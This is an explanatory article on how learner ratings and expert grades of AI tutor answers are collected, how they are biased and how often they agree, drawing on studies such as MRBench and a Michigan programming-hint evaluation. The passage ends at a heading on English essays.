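# Learner ratings and expert grades of AI tutor answers: how far they agree, how each is biased and what each measures

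## What do learner ratings and expert grades each claim to measure?

An AI tutor is a language-model system that answers learners' questions or gives feedback on their work. The schools, universities and companies that run AI tutors judge them mainly by learner ratings and expert grades. A learner rating is a learner's report of whether an answer helped, such as a thumbs up or a score from 1 to 5. An expert grade is a teacher's or subject specialist's judgement of the answer, usually against a rubric (a written list of criteria). Learners and experts often disagree about the same answer, as in the two invented cases that follow.

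A student in an introductory statistics course asks an AI tutor what a p-value of 0.03 means. The tutor replies that there is a 3% chance that the null hypothesis, the assumption of no effect, is true. The student clicks thumbs up because this is the first explanation they can follow and it gets them through the homework, which asks only whether to reject the hypothesis at the 5% level. A statistics lecturer marks the same answer wrong because a p-value doesn't give the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.03 means that if the null hypothesis were true, data at least this extreme would turn up 3% of the time.

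A programming student has written a function to find the largest number in a list. It starts from 0 and replaces that value whenever a number is bigger, so it returns 0 for a list of negative numbers. The AI tutor hints at the bug by asking what happens if every number in the list is negative. A programming teacher gives the hint full marks because it picks out the only bug and leaves the repair to the student. The student marks it unhelpful. They had asked because they had already seen the function fail on negative numbers, and they could not work out which value to start from instead.

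Students in 2026 use AI tutors in course discussion forums, programming exercises and homework platforms. The OECD's *Generative AI as a teaching assistant* (2026) describes JeepyTA, a University of Pennsylvania system that posts on course forums, answers questions about deadlines and readings, and comments on essays and code. Instructors had used it in 14 courses at three American institutions by spring 2025. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tutor at Berkeley that comments whenever a student in the introductory programming course submits code that fails a test. CS50, Harvard's introductory computer science course, has its own version of ChatGPT, the "duck", which leads students towards answers "rather than spoiling them outright". Khanmigo, the tutor on the practice website Khan Academy, gives hints and questions instead of solutions. It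 used to sit in a separate tab but now appears automatically after a wrong answer, according to Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*.

Several of these tutors withhold the solution on purpose. A learner who wants the solution and a teacher who wants it withheld can therefore disagree about an answer they both understand.

### Five things that people call quality

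Someone who calls a tutor's answer good may mean that it was accurate, that it felt helpful, that it taught well, that the learner acted on it, or that the learner knew more afterwards. Any of these can be true without the others.

An answer is accurate if what it says is true and fits the question or the learner's work. A true remark about loops, for example, does not fit code whose fault lies elsewhere. Anyone who knows the subject can check accuracy at any time from the log, because it does not depend on how the learner reacted. Learners can sometimes check it themselves by running the program or looking at an answer key, though usually only after acting on the answer. The statistics student had no such check, because the false definition led to the right homework answer.

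Perceived helpfulness is how useful the learner says the answer was. Only the learner can report it, and can do so within seconds. The rating may become outdated if, for example, the statistics student loses marks in the exam and no longer thinks the answer was helpful. Niousha and colleagues collected these ratings from Berkeley students and state that they do not claim perceived helpfulness reflects learning. They use the ratings to check whether their other measures match what students experienced.

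How well an answer teaches, for instance by guiding without giving the solution away, is its pedagogical quality. A teacher can grade this from the transcript at any time, preferably with the earlier conversation to hand. Views of good teaching vary more than views of what a p-value is, so much depends on the rubric. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Pedagogy into Focus*, set out five levels for answers on course forums:

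1. clearing up a confusion
2. deepening understanding of the subject
3. prompting analysis and argument
4. getting students to examine their own thinking
5. drawing classmates into building knowledge together

A correct definition of the p-value might reach only the lowest of these levels.

Uptake is whether the learner acts on the answer, which shows in their next attempt, often minutes later. Researchers can observe it without asking for anyone's opinion because the course software stores both versions of the work. Niousha and colleagues compared each code submission with the next one. A language model then labelled each sentence of the tutor's comment for whether it had influenced the edit and, if so, whether the student had applied it correctly. These labels are partly guesswork, because a student may fix a bug without having read the comment. A correct edit also doesn't prove that the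 student understood the advice. With the tutor that Berkeley used in autumn 2024, students correctly applied on average 68% of the advice they took up when the comment had revealed the answer and 51% when it had not, a difference that Niousha and colleagues attribute to copying.

Learning gain is the improvement from a test before tutoring to a test after it, with no help from the tutor in either. Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026), in *StudentBench*, measured it for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, as

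learning gain = score after tutoring − score before tutoring

with both scores as percentages of questions correct. A student who gets 14 of 27 questions right before an hour of tutoring and 18 of 27 after it moves from 52% to 67%, a gain of 15 percentage points. The second test used new questions, which the tutors never saw, and a comparison group spent the hour watching unrelated videos. The ban on help during the tests is essential. As Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, point out, performing efficiently with AI assistance is not the same as developing the skill to perform alone. An examiner can see a learning gain only once the tutoring is over, and it belongs to the whole session. Nobody can say which of the hour's many answers earned the four extra marks.

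In practice, both learner ratings and expert grades mix these qualities. The Berkeley students chose from five options, from "helpful, all fixed" down to "misleading or wrong feedback". The top option records whether the code now works as much as whether the comment helped. To choose the bottom option, students who have just asked for help must judge whether the feedback is accurate.

Expert grades also combine several qualities. Phung, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Gaps Between Student and Expert Evaluations of AI-Generated Programming Hints*, had two experts grade hints from a Python course at the University of Michigan. A hint counted as high-quality only if it was correct, informative and comprehensible, and left the student something to work out. A correct, clear hint that gave away the fix therefore counted as low-quality, so a low expert grade doesn't necessarily mean that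 the expert found a mistake.

### What the learner knows and what the expert knows

Learners know what confused them but are poorly equipped to check the answer, because they asked without knowing it. Experts can check the answer but have to infer the learner's confusion from a question or a piece of code.

One of the Michigan hints shows how that inference can fail. The assignment was to load every Excel file in a folder and combine the data, but the student's program loaded only one file. The AI tutor's hint asked whether the file path was right, and the experts approved of it. The student, who had typed a note before asking for the hint saying that the trouble was how to merge the sheets, rated it unhelpful. The software did not use the note in writing the hint, and the experts' rubric had no criterion for whether a hint met the student's own concern. Both judgments were right, because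 the experts were judging whether the hint met their criteria and the student was judging whether it helped.

Students can also find a hint helpful when experts grade it low, without either being wrong. Phung and colleagues found eleven such hints, most of them partly incorrect. They suggest that students probably used the correct part to fix their bugs, in which case the students were right to rate the hints as helpful.

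The same person can judge an AI tutor differently as a learner and as a teacher. In *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, Google's LearnLM Team (2025) had 189 educators play students in conversations with pairs of AI models, then pick the conversation in which they could better reach their learning goal. On that question, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o tied for first place. When a pool of 206 educators and specialists reviewed the same conversations as observers, Gemini alone came first. One educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but added that as a tutor it was "not good at all". The rankings are weak evidence about what real learners prefer, because Google was testing its own product and teachers were standing in for students. The educator's remark is still useful because it compares the two roles for the same person and conversation.

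In some disagreements between a learner and an expert, one of them is wrong. The statistics student was wrong if the thumbs up meant "this definition is true", but if it meant "I can now do my homework", the student and the lecturer were both right. Nobody can tell from the click alone which the student meant.

### One learner's rating and a community's

A learner rating is about one answer and one person's difficulty with it. A community rating combines the ratings of many learners or forum members into a single score or ranking, which supports claims about how well an answer or tutor suits learners in general.

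A simple model shows what the combining achieves. Suppose that learner *i* gives the rating

*r*ᵢ = *q* + *b* + *e*ᵢ

where *q* is how useful the answer really is to a typical learner, *b* is an error that all the raters share, and *e*ᵢ is whatever is peculiar to this learner: mood, prior knowledge, the particular thing that had them stuck. If the learners rate independently, the peculiar part of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* as the number of raters *n* grows, so 100 raters cut it to a tenth. The shared error *b* stays exactly as large as it was.

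If 100 students received the invented hint about negative numbers and most had not yet noticed that failure, the average rating could be high and hide the one student who needed something else. That average would be fair for judging the hint but would not help that student. In the other invented case, however, beginners share a reason for finding the false definition of the p-value attractive, so 100 thumbs up could all reflect the same mistake. A forum where knowledgeable members also vote may have a smaller shared error. But if voters can see earlier votes, their judgements are no longer independent, and 100 votes provide less evidence than 100 independent ones would.

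Northcutt and colleagues treat their own data with this caution. Students in their study could press a button to dispute the answer to a practice problem, and the researchers describe these flags as records of disagreement, "not verified errors". A single flag doesn't show whether the student or the answer key was wrong, but a developer can use dispute rates to decide which tutor's answer keys to check first. Students disputed about 11% of the quantitative problems they answered with the tutor that ran on GPT-5.4 mini, the highest rate of any tutor.

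Pooling also cannot recover the opinions of people who never used the tutor. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools who had Khanmigo available during remedial mathematics sessions. Nearly all of them tried it, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. An average rating from such a school would mostly reflect the opinions of students who liked the tutor enough to keep using it.

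### Whose judgement should count?

One can reasonably argue that learners are the best judges of what helps them, that only experts can judge answers soundly, or that only later test results count.

The argument for learner ratings is that learners are best placed to judge whether an answer helped them. They also decide whether to keep using a tutor. Barshay reports that students in Tennessee largely stopped using Khanmigo once it responded to their requests for answers with questions and hints. A tutor that students abandon teaches very little, even if teachers admire it. Some learners do want more than the answer, despite the usual objection that students want nothing else. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024) describes three adults learning Python who did not want a tutor to give too much away, because they took pride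 in doing things themselves. These were keen volunteers, though, and students in a remedial mathematics class may want something different. Evidence that learners rate false answers as highly as true ones would most weaken the case for their ratings. Even then, one could still argue that learners should judge whether they got help and somebody else should judge whether the answer was true.

For people who trust experts, the statistics student shows the problem with learner ratings. The student felt helped because of the error, so even a sincere rating would not reveal it. Jurenka and colleagues add that developers train language models to be "helpful" in a sense that is often at odds with learning, and that easy access to expert-sounding information can give students an illusion of mastery. A developer who then tuned a tutor on learner ratings might be rewarding that illusion. Instructors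 who use JeepyTA can hold its answers for checking before students see them, which the OECD chapter considers particularly useful in subjects where misconceptions are common on the web and therefore in the model. The Excel hint is evidence against relying on experts, because they graded the text of the hint and missed what the student was asking. The case for experts is weaker still if they disagree with each other, or if the answers they prefer leave students no better off.

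Readers who care mainly about learning may prefer test results, since both kinds of rating are opinions. Fischer, Rau and Rilke, in *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, found that students with unrestricted access to an AI tutor outscored those who had to read on their own first, a result that teachers who believe in making students try first would not have predicted. But a test measures only what the examiner included, and a fair comparison needs a group of students without the tutor. The LearnLM Team want randomized trials of learning but expect expert comparisons to remain essential, because field research is slow and expensive. An end-of-term exam might also reveal a misunderstanding of p-values only weeks after the tutor taught it, whereas a lecturer who reads the log can correct the answer the same evening.

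## How are learner ratings and expert grades collected?

Most learner ratings come from a button beside the answer or a survey at the end of a course. Experts usually grade later, by reading a sample of the saved answers. Whoever runs the tutor chooses what to ask, when to ask it and whom to ask, and each choice can change the result by tens of percentage points.

### What each learner rating asks

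Learners can give a thumbs up or thumbs down with one click, usually without being asked a question, so nobody could tell what the statistics student's click meant. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026) put like and dislike buttons on automatic comments about university students' English essays. Students who clicked dislike could add a written report, and they did so for 22 of 45 dislikes. Every report was about a factual error or a badly placed highlight. The reasons for the other 23 dislikes are unknown, though some may have come from students who found a comment correct but useless.

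Phung and colleagues asked Michigan students to mark each hint "Helpful" or "Unhelpful". With an error flag, such as the dispute button in StudentBench, learners can only report that something is wrong. A missing flag is weak evidence that an answer is correct, since a learner who believes a false answer has no reason to press the button.

A scale from 1 to 5 lets learners show how good or bad they found an answer. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026) used one to ask machine learning students how useful the written feedback on their homework was. Teaching assistants had written some of that feedback with the help of AI drafts. People rate generously on such scales. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), people who had just talked to a chatbot gave it many 5s, while the scores that software inferred from interviews about the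 same chats included far more 1s and 2s. Part of that gap may come from the software, but 5s are still weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

The labels on a scale can change what it measures. Niousha and colleagues gave Berkeley programming students these five:

- 5: helpful, all fixed
- 4: helpful, not all fixed
- 3: not helpful but made sense
- 2: not helpful and did not make sense
- 1: misleading or wrong feedback

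The scale covers understanding as well as working code and accuracy, because the step from 2 to 3 depends on whether the comment made sense to the student. A student who gets an excellent hint about one bug but still has another to fix has to choose 4. Niousha and colleagues counted 4 and 5 as helpful and all other scores as not helpful, rather than averaging them.

The success rate a developer reports for a tutor can depend heavily on where they draw that line. In *61A Bot Report*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Qi and colleagues (2024) had earlier collected 7,459 ratings of AI hints in the same Berkeley course. Students called the hint helpful in 70% of ratings, but said it was helpful and the problem was now resolved in only 32%.

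Researchers can avoid mixing several qualities into one rating by asking about each separately. In *A Large-Scale Real-World Evaluation of an LLM-Based Virtual Teaching Assistant*, Kweon, Nam and colleagues (2025) did so when they surveyed students in a graduate AI programming course in South Korea before, during and after the assistant's deployment. Between the first survey and the last, average helpfulness fell from 3.64 to 3.54 while trust rose from 3.27 to 3.51, so asking about only one of them would have given a misleading picture of how students' opinions changed. The first helpfulness score reflected only what students expected, because none of them had used the assistant yet.

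In end-of-term surveys, students rate the tutor as a whole. In *An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering* (2026), students said whether the assistant was "beneficial in supporting my learning in the course" and, separately, whether they would prefer it to a real tutor. A student can easily agree with the first and reject the second. Surveys like this can compare the tutor with other kinds of help, which a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating cannot, but they cannot identify which individual answers misled a student.

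On a forum, readers can vote an answer up or down, the asker can accept it, and an instructor can endorse it. *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (2026) describes a course forum where the AI answered almost at once and the instructor reviewed its answer, typically within 24 hours. If such a forum also had votes, students voting before the review would be judging the AI's answer alone, but later voters might just repeat the instructor's verdict.

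In a side-by-side comparison, the rater chooses between two answers or two whole conversations and doesn't have to interpret a rating scale. The educators in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, who did not know which model was which, preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro to ChatGPT-4o in 61% of match-ups and to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in 82%. These percentages don't show whether any of the tutors was good enough to use, because raters could also prefer one poor tutor to another 61% of the time.

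### Who rates, and how that skews the result

Suppose an AI tutor gives 1,000 answers and 800 of them satisfy the learner. If learners rate 20% of the answers that satisfy them and 60% of those that don't, the tutor gets 160 thumbs up and 120 thumbs down. The approval rate is then 57% (160 of 280), even though 80% of the answers satisfied the learner. More data would not close this gap, because the approval rate would still be 57% with 100,000 answers.

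The size of the error depends on the ratio between the two response rates:

observed odds of approval = true odds × (response rate of the satisfied ÷ response rate of the dissatisfied)

Here the true odds of satisfaction are 800 to 200, or 4 to 1. Satisfied learners respond a third as often as dissatisfied ones, so the observed odds are 4 to 3, or 57% approval. If 3% of both groups had responded, measured approval would have been about 80%. A low response rate therefore makes the estimate noisier but doesn't by itself bias it. Bias arises when the decision to rate depends on what the rating would be, which statisticians call "missing not at random".

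Clicks alone don't show whether satisfied or dissatisfied learners are more likely to rate an answer. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) assumes that dissatisfied users always click more, and cites a deployed system whose quality was 34% according to its ratings but 83% according to the corrected estimate. But 92% of the ratings that Coyne and colleagues collected were likes. True satisfaction would have been 80% if satisfied students were three times as likely to click as dissatisfied ones, or 97% if dissatisfied students were three times as likely.

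Response rates vary widely. Phung and colleagues got ratings for 139 of 158 hints (88%), but only from the 34 of 74 students who had chosen to switch the hints on and then asked for some. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues got ratings for 27% of hints, and the later Berkeley study got them for 38% of submissions. In the English course, students rated about 3% of the comments they looked at. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on 0.6% of turns in a coding chat for professional developers. Some data sets of thumbs ratings are still large. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses tens of thousands a month from users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, about three quarters of them positive in late 2024, but warns that the users who leave ratings are self-selected and their conversations may not be typical.

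Surveys get more replies when courses push for them. The response rate for Berkeley's end-of-term survey was 49% in autumn 2023 and 89% the following spring. The motion picture course made its questions compulsory and gave students 1% of the course grade for completing the survey. Kweon and colleagues also made their surveys compulsory and told students that their answers would not affect their grades. This pressure brings in students who would otherwise not have replied, but some of them will click through without thinking. The Berkeley surveys were not anonymous, which may have made students kinder about their instructors' bot.

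As with Khanmigo in Tennessee, selection starts before anyone is asked for a rating. Half of the students in the English course never opened the grammar feedback. In the Korean course, 237 of 472 students never used the assistant, while six students accounted for 1,154 of its 3,869 exchanges. A few students can also dominate the ratings. In the English course, 188 students rated one comment each, while the ten most active gave a median of 18.5 ratings. Averaging each student's ratings first, and then averaging across students, would give those ten less weight.

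Reweighting can correct part of the bias that arises when learners rate answers on some topics more often than others. Morandi and Viswanathan group questions by topic, calculate the approval rate for each topic, and weight it by that topic's share of all questions. Suppose that half of a tutor's questions are about deadlines, with 95% approval, and half are about proofs, with 55%, but 90% of the ratings are for answers about proofs. The plain average is 59% and the reweighted average is 75%.

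This basic correction assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate answers within a topic, which is doubtful. In a simulation by Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco, more elaborate versions still missed the true quality by 22 to 33 points when they had no outside information about response rates. With rough figures for how often users give a thumbs up and how heavily thumbs down outweigh thumbs up, the best version missed by 4 to 13 points.

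A simpler option for a course team is to pick 100 answers at random and follow up with those learners until nearly all have replied. For the invented tutor above, this would usually give a figure within about 8 points of the true 80%, whereas the 280 voluntary ratings were off by 23 points.

### From votes to a community rating

The obvious way to combine ratings is to average them, but an average ignores how many there are. An answer with three approvals out of three would rank above one with 90 out of 100, although the second has far more behind it. Many ranking systems therefore use the Wilson lower bound, which is roughly the lowest true approval rate that is still compatible with the votes:

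lower bound = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* − *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of approvals, *n* is the number of ratings and *z* is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence. When everybody approves, the formula simplifies to *n*/(*n* + *z*²), so three out of three gives 3/6.84, or about 0.44. Ninety out of 100 gives about 0.83 and ranks first.

The Wilson bound assumes the voters are a random sample, so it doesn't correct for selection. For the 160 approvals out of 280 in the invented example, the full Wilson interval runs from 51% to 63%, which looks precise but doesn't contain the true 80%.

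Side-by-side choices need a different method, because not every tutor meets every other tutor equally often. The Bradley-Terry model gives each tutor a strength θ and assumes that

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

The model can then predict match-ups that nobody has judged. In the two results above, Gemini's odds were 82 to 18 (about 4.6) against GPT-4o and 61 to 39 (about 1.6) against ChatGPT-4o. Dividing the first by the second gives ChatGPT-4o odds of about 2.9 against GPT-4o, a predicted win rate of 74%. The prediction depends on the assumption that one scale of strength fits everybody. If beginners prefer one tutor and advanced students another, the model averages their preferences into a ranking that may suit neither group.

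Mahinpei and colleagues used Bradley-Terry to choose an AI model for drafting feedback. Five teaching assistants ranked drafts from four models, along with the option of writing the feedback from scratch. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.45, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.25 and writing from scratch scored −1.09. These scores imply that the assistants would prefer o4-mini to writing from scratch 82% of the time, but to DeepSeek-R1 only 55% of the time. The ranking showed that the assistants wanted a draft, but it gave little evidence of which of these two models they preferred, because the models' uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely.

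### When voters can see earlier votes

Forum votes also suffer from herding, in which visible earlier votes sway later ones. A comment with a high score may attract more up-votes because of the score or because it is good, and ordinary voting records don't show which. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that he, Lev Muchnik and Sinan Aral ran a randomised experiment for this reason.

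For five months, three researchers added a false up-vote or down-vote to randomly chosen comments on a news site similar to Reddit and left the rest alone. Of 101,281 comments, 4,049 got a false up-vote and 1,942 got a false down-vote, according to iiab.live's *Social influence bias*. Random assignment made the groups similar in quality at the start.

The next reader was 32% more likely to up-vote a comment with a false up-vote than an untouched one, according to MIT News. For example, if 50 in 1,000 readers would up-vote an untouched comment, 66 would up-vote one with a false up-vote. Comments with false up-votes ended with ratings 25% higher on average. False down-votes drew some further down-votes, but enough readers corrected them with up-votes that the average final rating hardly changed, so herding mostly inflates scores. Taylor adds that the false votes led more people to vote and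 changed how the same groups voted, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

It is not clear how much of this carries over to answers on a course forum. The experiment found herding in the politics, business, and culture and society categories, but none in IT or economics. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016), which modelled five years of activity on 250 Stack Exchange communities, found that other people's choices had little influence. The experiment is better evidence that herding exists, because it added random false votes and that study did not. But Stack Exchange is more like a course forum, and people there may find it easier to check whether an answer works.

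The order of answers also matters on Stack Exchange. In August 2009 the network began to shuffle answers with equal scores, which it had previously listed from oldest to newest. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) compared the two arrangements and found that an older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen when it was listed first than when the order was random. Stack Exchange normally sorts answers by their votes so far (*Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, 2019), so an early vote can move an answer up the page, where it collects more votes.

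An AI tutor replies within seconds, so on a shared forum its answer would often get this head start over a classmate's. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) proposes a statistical correction for the effects of both position and herding. Forum owners could also prevent much of this bias by shuffling the answers and hiding each score until the reader has voted.

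### How experts grade

Experts can rarely read every answer, so they usually grade a sample. In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026) drew 200 questions at random from the 1,140 that students had asked in one semester. They dropped 30 that contained personal information or were of poor quality, for example because they lacked context. Dropping vague questions makes grading possible, but a tutor in a real course has to answer them too, so the grades probably overstate its performance slightly.

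Some samples are deliberately unrepresentative. In Coyne and colleagues' study, four English teachers graded 581 of almost 145,000 comments. About half of the 581 were comments that students had viewed or rated. The researchers balanced the other half across systems and students' levels of English. They also reduced the share of common error types by weighting each comment by one over the square root of its error type's frequency, so a type 100 times as common as another appears only 10 times as often in the sample. The teachers therefore saw more of the rare errors, but their average grade for this half doesn't describe the comments that a typical student received.

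Next, someone has to write the rubric, including a rule for combining several judgements into one grade. Phung and colleagues pass a hint only if it meets all four of their criteria. If hints had a 90% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, only 66% would pass under this rule. A team that reported the criteria separately would report 90% on each for the same hints.

Van Mullem and colleagues instead had an expert write a reference answer to each question. Graders then scored other answers from 0 to 5 by how well they covered the reference answer's teaching points. In one case, a student's program converted angles to radians but never stored the results. The reference answer explained that the student had to assign each converted value to a variable. A fluent answer about the distance formula further down the program would miss this point and rightly score low. But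 if an answer made a useful point the expert hadn't thought of, it would get no credit for that point.

*Howzat?* (2024) compares the AI's hints with hints written by human experts to judge whether the AI's are better. This comparison is useful to a school deciding whether to replace or supplement the help it now offers, but it makes the AI look better wherever the human hints are poor.

Graders need training because they can interpret even a careful rubric differently. In the study by Mahinpei and colleagues, two instructors and a head teaching assistant compared feedback that teaching assistants had written with and without an AI draft. They first judged the same ten pairs separately, then discussed them. At least two of the three agreed on nine of the ten pairs. Most of the disagreement was about whether a slight preference counted as a preference, so the researchers added separate options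 for mild and strong preferences before the main round.

They also blinded the experts, because one who distrusts AI might otherwise mark it down on sight. The experts saw the question, the student's work and the score but not which feedback had involved AI. The order within each pair was random, since a tired expert might favour whichever feedback comes first. Blinding hides only the label, so a grader who knows how chatbots write may still guess the source.

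Double grading means that two people grade the same answer independently. It doubles the grading work, so most teams do it for only part of the sample. In *Exploring How Multiple Levels of GPT-Generated Programming Hints Support or Disappoint Novices* (2024), two experts double-graded a random 20% of the hint requests. Mahinpei's experts overlapped only on the ten training pairs, and each then judged 35 more pairs alone. Without a second grade for those 35 pairs, there is no way to tell from them whether an expert was unusually fond of long comments.

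When two graders differ, they can talk until they agree, average their grades, call in a third person or report both grades. The two experts in the Michigan study discussed every hint together from the start. This catches mistakes, but it leaves no record of how often they would have disagreed. Discussion doesn't always end in agreement. When Coyne's teachers reviewed some of their differences, each kept their original rating and gave a reason. Averaging such grades would hide a real disagreement about teaching.

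### The MRBench rubric

Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, wrote a rubric that several later studies have reused. It is for one situation, in which a student has just made a mistake or shown confusion in school mathematics and the tutor has to reply. Their data set, MRBench, contains 192 such conversations and 1,596 replies from seven AI models and from human tutors. Graders answer eight questions about each reply:

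| Dimension | Question for the grader | Desired label |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | Has the tutor recognised the mistake? | Yes |
| Mistake location | Does the reply point to a genuine mistake and where it is? | Yes |
| Revealing of the answer | Does the tutor give away the final answer, right or wrong? | No |
| Providing guidance | Does the reply offer correct and relevant help, such as a hint or example? | Yes |
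| Actionability | Is it clear what the student should do next? | Yes |
| Coherence | Does the reply fit what the student said before? | Yes |
| Tutor tone | Is the tone encouraging, neutral or offensive? | Encouraging |
| Human-likeness | Does the reply sound natural? | Yes |

Most questions also allow "to some extent". The score for each dimension is the share of replies with the desired label:

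score = replies with the desired label ÷ replies graded

A reply that identifies the mistake "to some extent" therefore counts the same as one that misses it. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when it came out in 2023, recognised the mistake in 181 of 192 replies (94%) but withheld the answer in only 102 (53%). Expert human tutors recognised the mistake in 76% of their replies and withheld the answer in 91%. Maurya and colleagues leave open how much each dimension should count, so the rubric alone can't establish which of the two taught better.

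Graders had to treat the dimensions as independent, which gives some odd but defensible results. For example, a reply that consists only of "24 × 10 = ?" offers no guidance but makes clear what the student should do next.

The choice of which labels count as desired can matter as much as the wording of a learner's rating scale. Llama-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, scored 16% on tone because most of its replies were neutral, which did not count as desired. It would score 100% if neutral also counted. Niousha and colleagues accepted neutral when they used the rubric at Berkeley, and both of their tutors scored 100%.

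MRBench grades are expert grades only in a loose sense. The four graders had postgraduate degrees in computer science but did not need teaching experience, because Maurya and colleagues thought it enough to understand middle-school mathematics and judge as a potential user would. The graders received a training document, spoken instructions and a trial round of eight conversations. Their background is probably fine for spotting a mistake in multiplication but more questionable for judging guidance. Two of them graded the same reply in 40 of the 192 conversations. A language model had played the student in 132 of the conversations, so no learner could have rated those replies for comparison.

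Programs have since been built to apply the rubric automatically. A 2025 competition, the BEA shared task, used four of the eight dimensions, and *AITutor-EvalKit* (2025) built a grading tool around the same four. The best programs in the competition scored roughly 0.58 to 0.72 on macro F1, where 1 is perfect, according to *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026). Niousha and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 apply all eight dimensions to more than 10,000 comments, and two people checked a sample of 20 interactions. Grading that many comments would be impractical for teachers, but the results depend on how the model interprets the rubric and need to be supported by human grades.

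### What each method records and loses

| Method | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A quick reaction to one answer | The reason, and the views of everyone who didn't click |
| Scale from 1 to 5 | How strongly the learner approves | A shared meaning for each number, especially if the labels mix several qualities |
| Error flag | A suspected mistake that someone can check | Mistakes that the learner believed |
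| Forum votes and endorsements | The combined view of many readers, sometimes with an instructor's check | Independence, if voters see earlier votes or the instructor's verdict |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two answers or tutors the rater prefers | Whether either was good enough |
| End-of-term survey | An overall impression, including from light users if the survey is compulsory | Which answers helped or misled |
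| Expert grade against a rubric | Whether an answer meets stated criteria | Anything the rubric leaves out, such as the learner's own concern |
| Expert grade against a reference answer | Whether an answer makes the points an expert would make | Good points that the expert didn't think of |
| Blind expert comparison | A preference less affected by views about AI | How good either answer was, and how a learner would have reacted |

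## How often do learners and experts agree about the same answers?

In the most direct test so far, students and experts agreed about 91 of 139 AI-written programming hints, or 65%. Phung and colleagues ran the test in their four-week Python course at the University of Michigan, where 34 of the 74 students asked for hints, up to three per assignment question. After the course, two experienced Python teachers graded the hints together. They passed a hint only if it met all four criteria of their rubric, including leaving the student some work to do.

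| | Experts passed it | Experts failed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student found it helpful | 68 | 11 | 79 |
| Student found it unhelpful | 37 | 23 | 60 |
| Total | 105 | 34 | 139 |

The experts passed 76% of the hints, while students found only 57% helpful. Of the 48 hints they disagreed on, the experts approved of 37 and the students approved of 11. If disagreements were equally likely to go either way, a split that lopsided would occur less than once in 1,000 tries. The evidence is a little weaker than that suggests, because each student gave about four ratings on average, and one student who was hard to please could account for several of the 37.

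Students' and experts' verdicts were related, although some of the 65% agreement would have come about by chance, since both groups approved of most hints. Students found a hint helpful 65% of the time when experts passed it and 32% of the time when experts failed it. Experts passed 86% of the hints that students found helpful, but also 62% of those that students rejected. A student's approval was therefore a fairly good sign that experts would approve too, but rejection was a poor sign of a bad hint, so a course team that read the rejected hints to find bad ones would find more good than bad by the experts' standard.

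### Why students rejected hints that experts passed

Phung and colleagues went back over the 37 hints and worked out a likely reason wherever the records allowed it:

- In 10 cases the hint was sound and gave away a sensible amount, but the student seemed to want more detail.
- In 8 cases it missed the student's main concern, as with the Excel files.
- In 4 cases it added nothing to hints the student already had for that question.
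- In 2 cases the student had an empty program or a completely wrong approach, and the hint dealt with a small bug.
- In 2 cases the student was on the right track, and the hint only pointed out what the unfinished code still lacked.
- In 11 cases they could find no reason.

In the 10 cases where the student seemed to want more detail, the student and the expert disagreed about teaching. Hints score higher on the rubric if they hold something back, but a student with an assignment due may not value that. A later test without hints could have shown whether holding back helped these students, but Phung and colleagues did not run one.

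It is harder to defend the experts' grades for the 16 hints with some other known reason. An expert who had taken the student's worry or the earlier hints into account might well have failed them. Phung and colleagues therefore added four criteria to the rubric:

- The hint addresses the student's main concern. If the student doesn't understand the task, for example, it explains the task and leaves the bug for later.
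- It contains something that earlier hints did not.
- It deals with the most important bug first, so a misunderstanding comes before a typing mistake.
- It suits the student's progress, with a plan or a refresher for someone far from a solution and help with bugs for someone close to one.

Experts who applied the longer rubric to the 16 hints failed all of them. This result is encouraging but close to circular, because the new criteria came from those same hints. If no other grade changed, agreement would rise from 65% to 77% (107 of 139). But a hint has to meet every criterion, so a longer rubric can only turn passes into fails. Both groups liked 68 hints, and each of these that failed under the longer rubric would become a new disagreement. Sixteen such failures would cancel the gain. Phung and colleagues say that this still needs checking.

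Most of the 11 hints that only students liked were partly incorrect, and one wrong remark is enough to fail a hint under this rubric.

Sending dissatisfied students to a teacher may not solve the problem either. In a later deployment by the same group, students could ask a human instructor when the AI's help wasn't enough. The instructors' feedback was incorrect or insufficient about half the time, according to *Trajectories Through Parsons Problems* (2026). These cases were probably harder than usual, since the AI had already failed to help with them.

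### The same comparison with English essays

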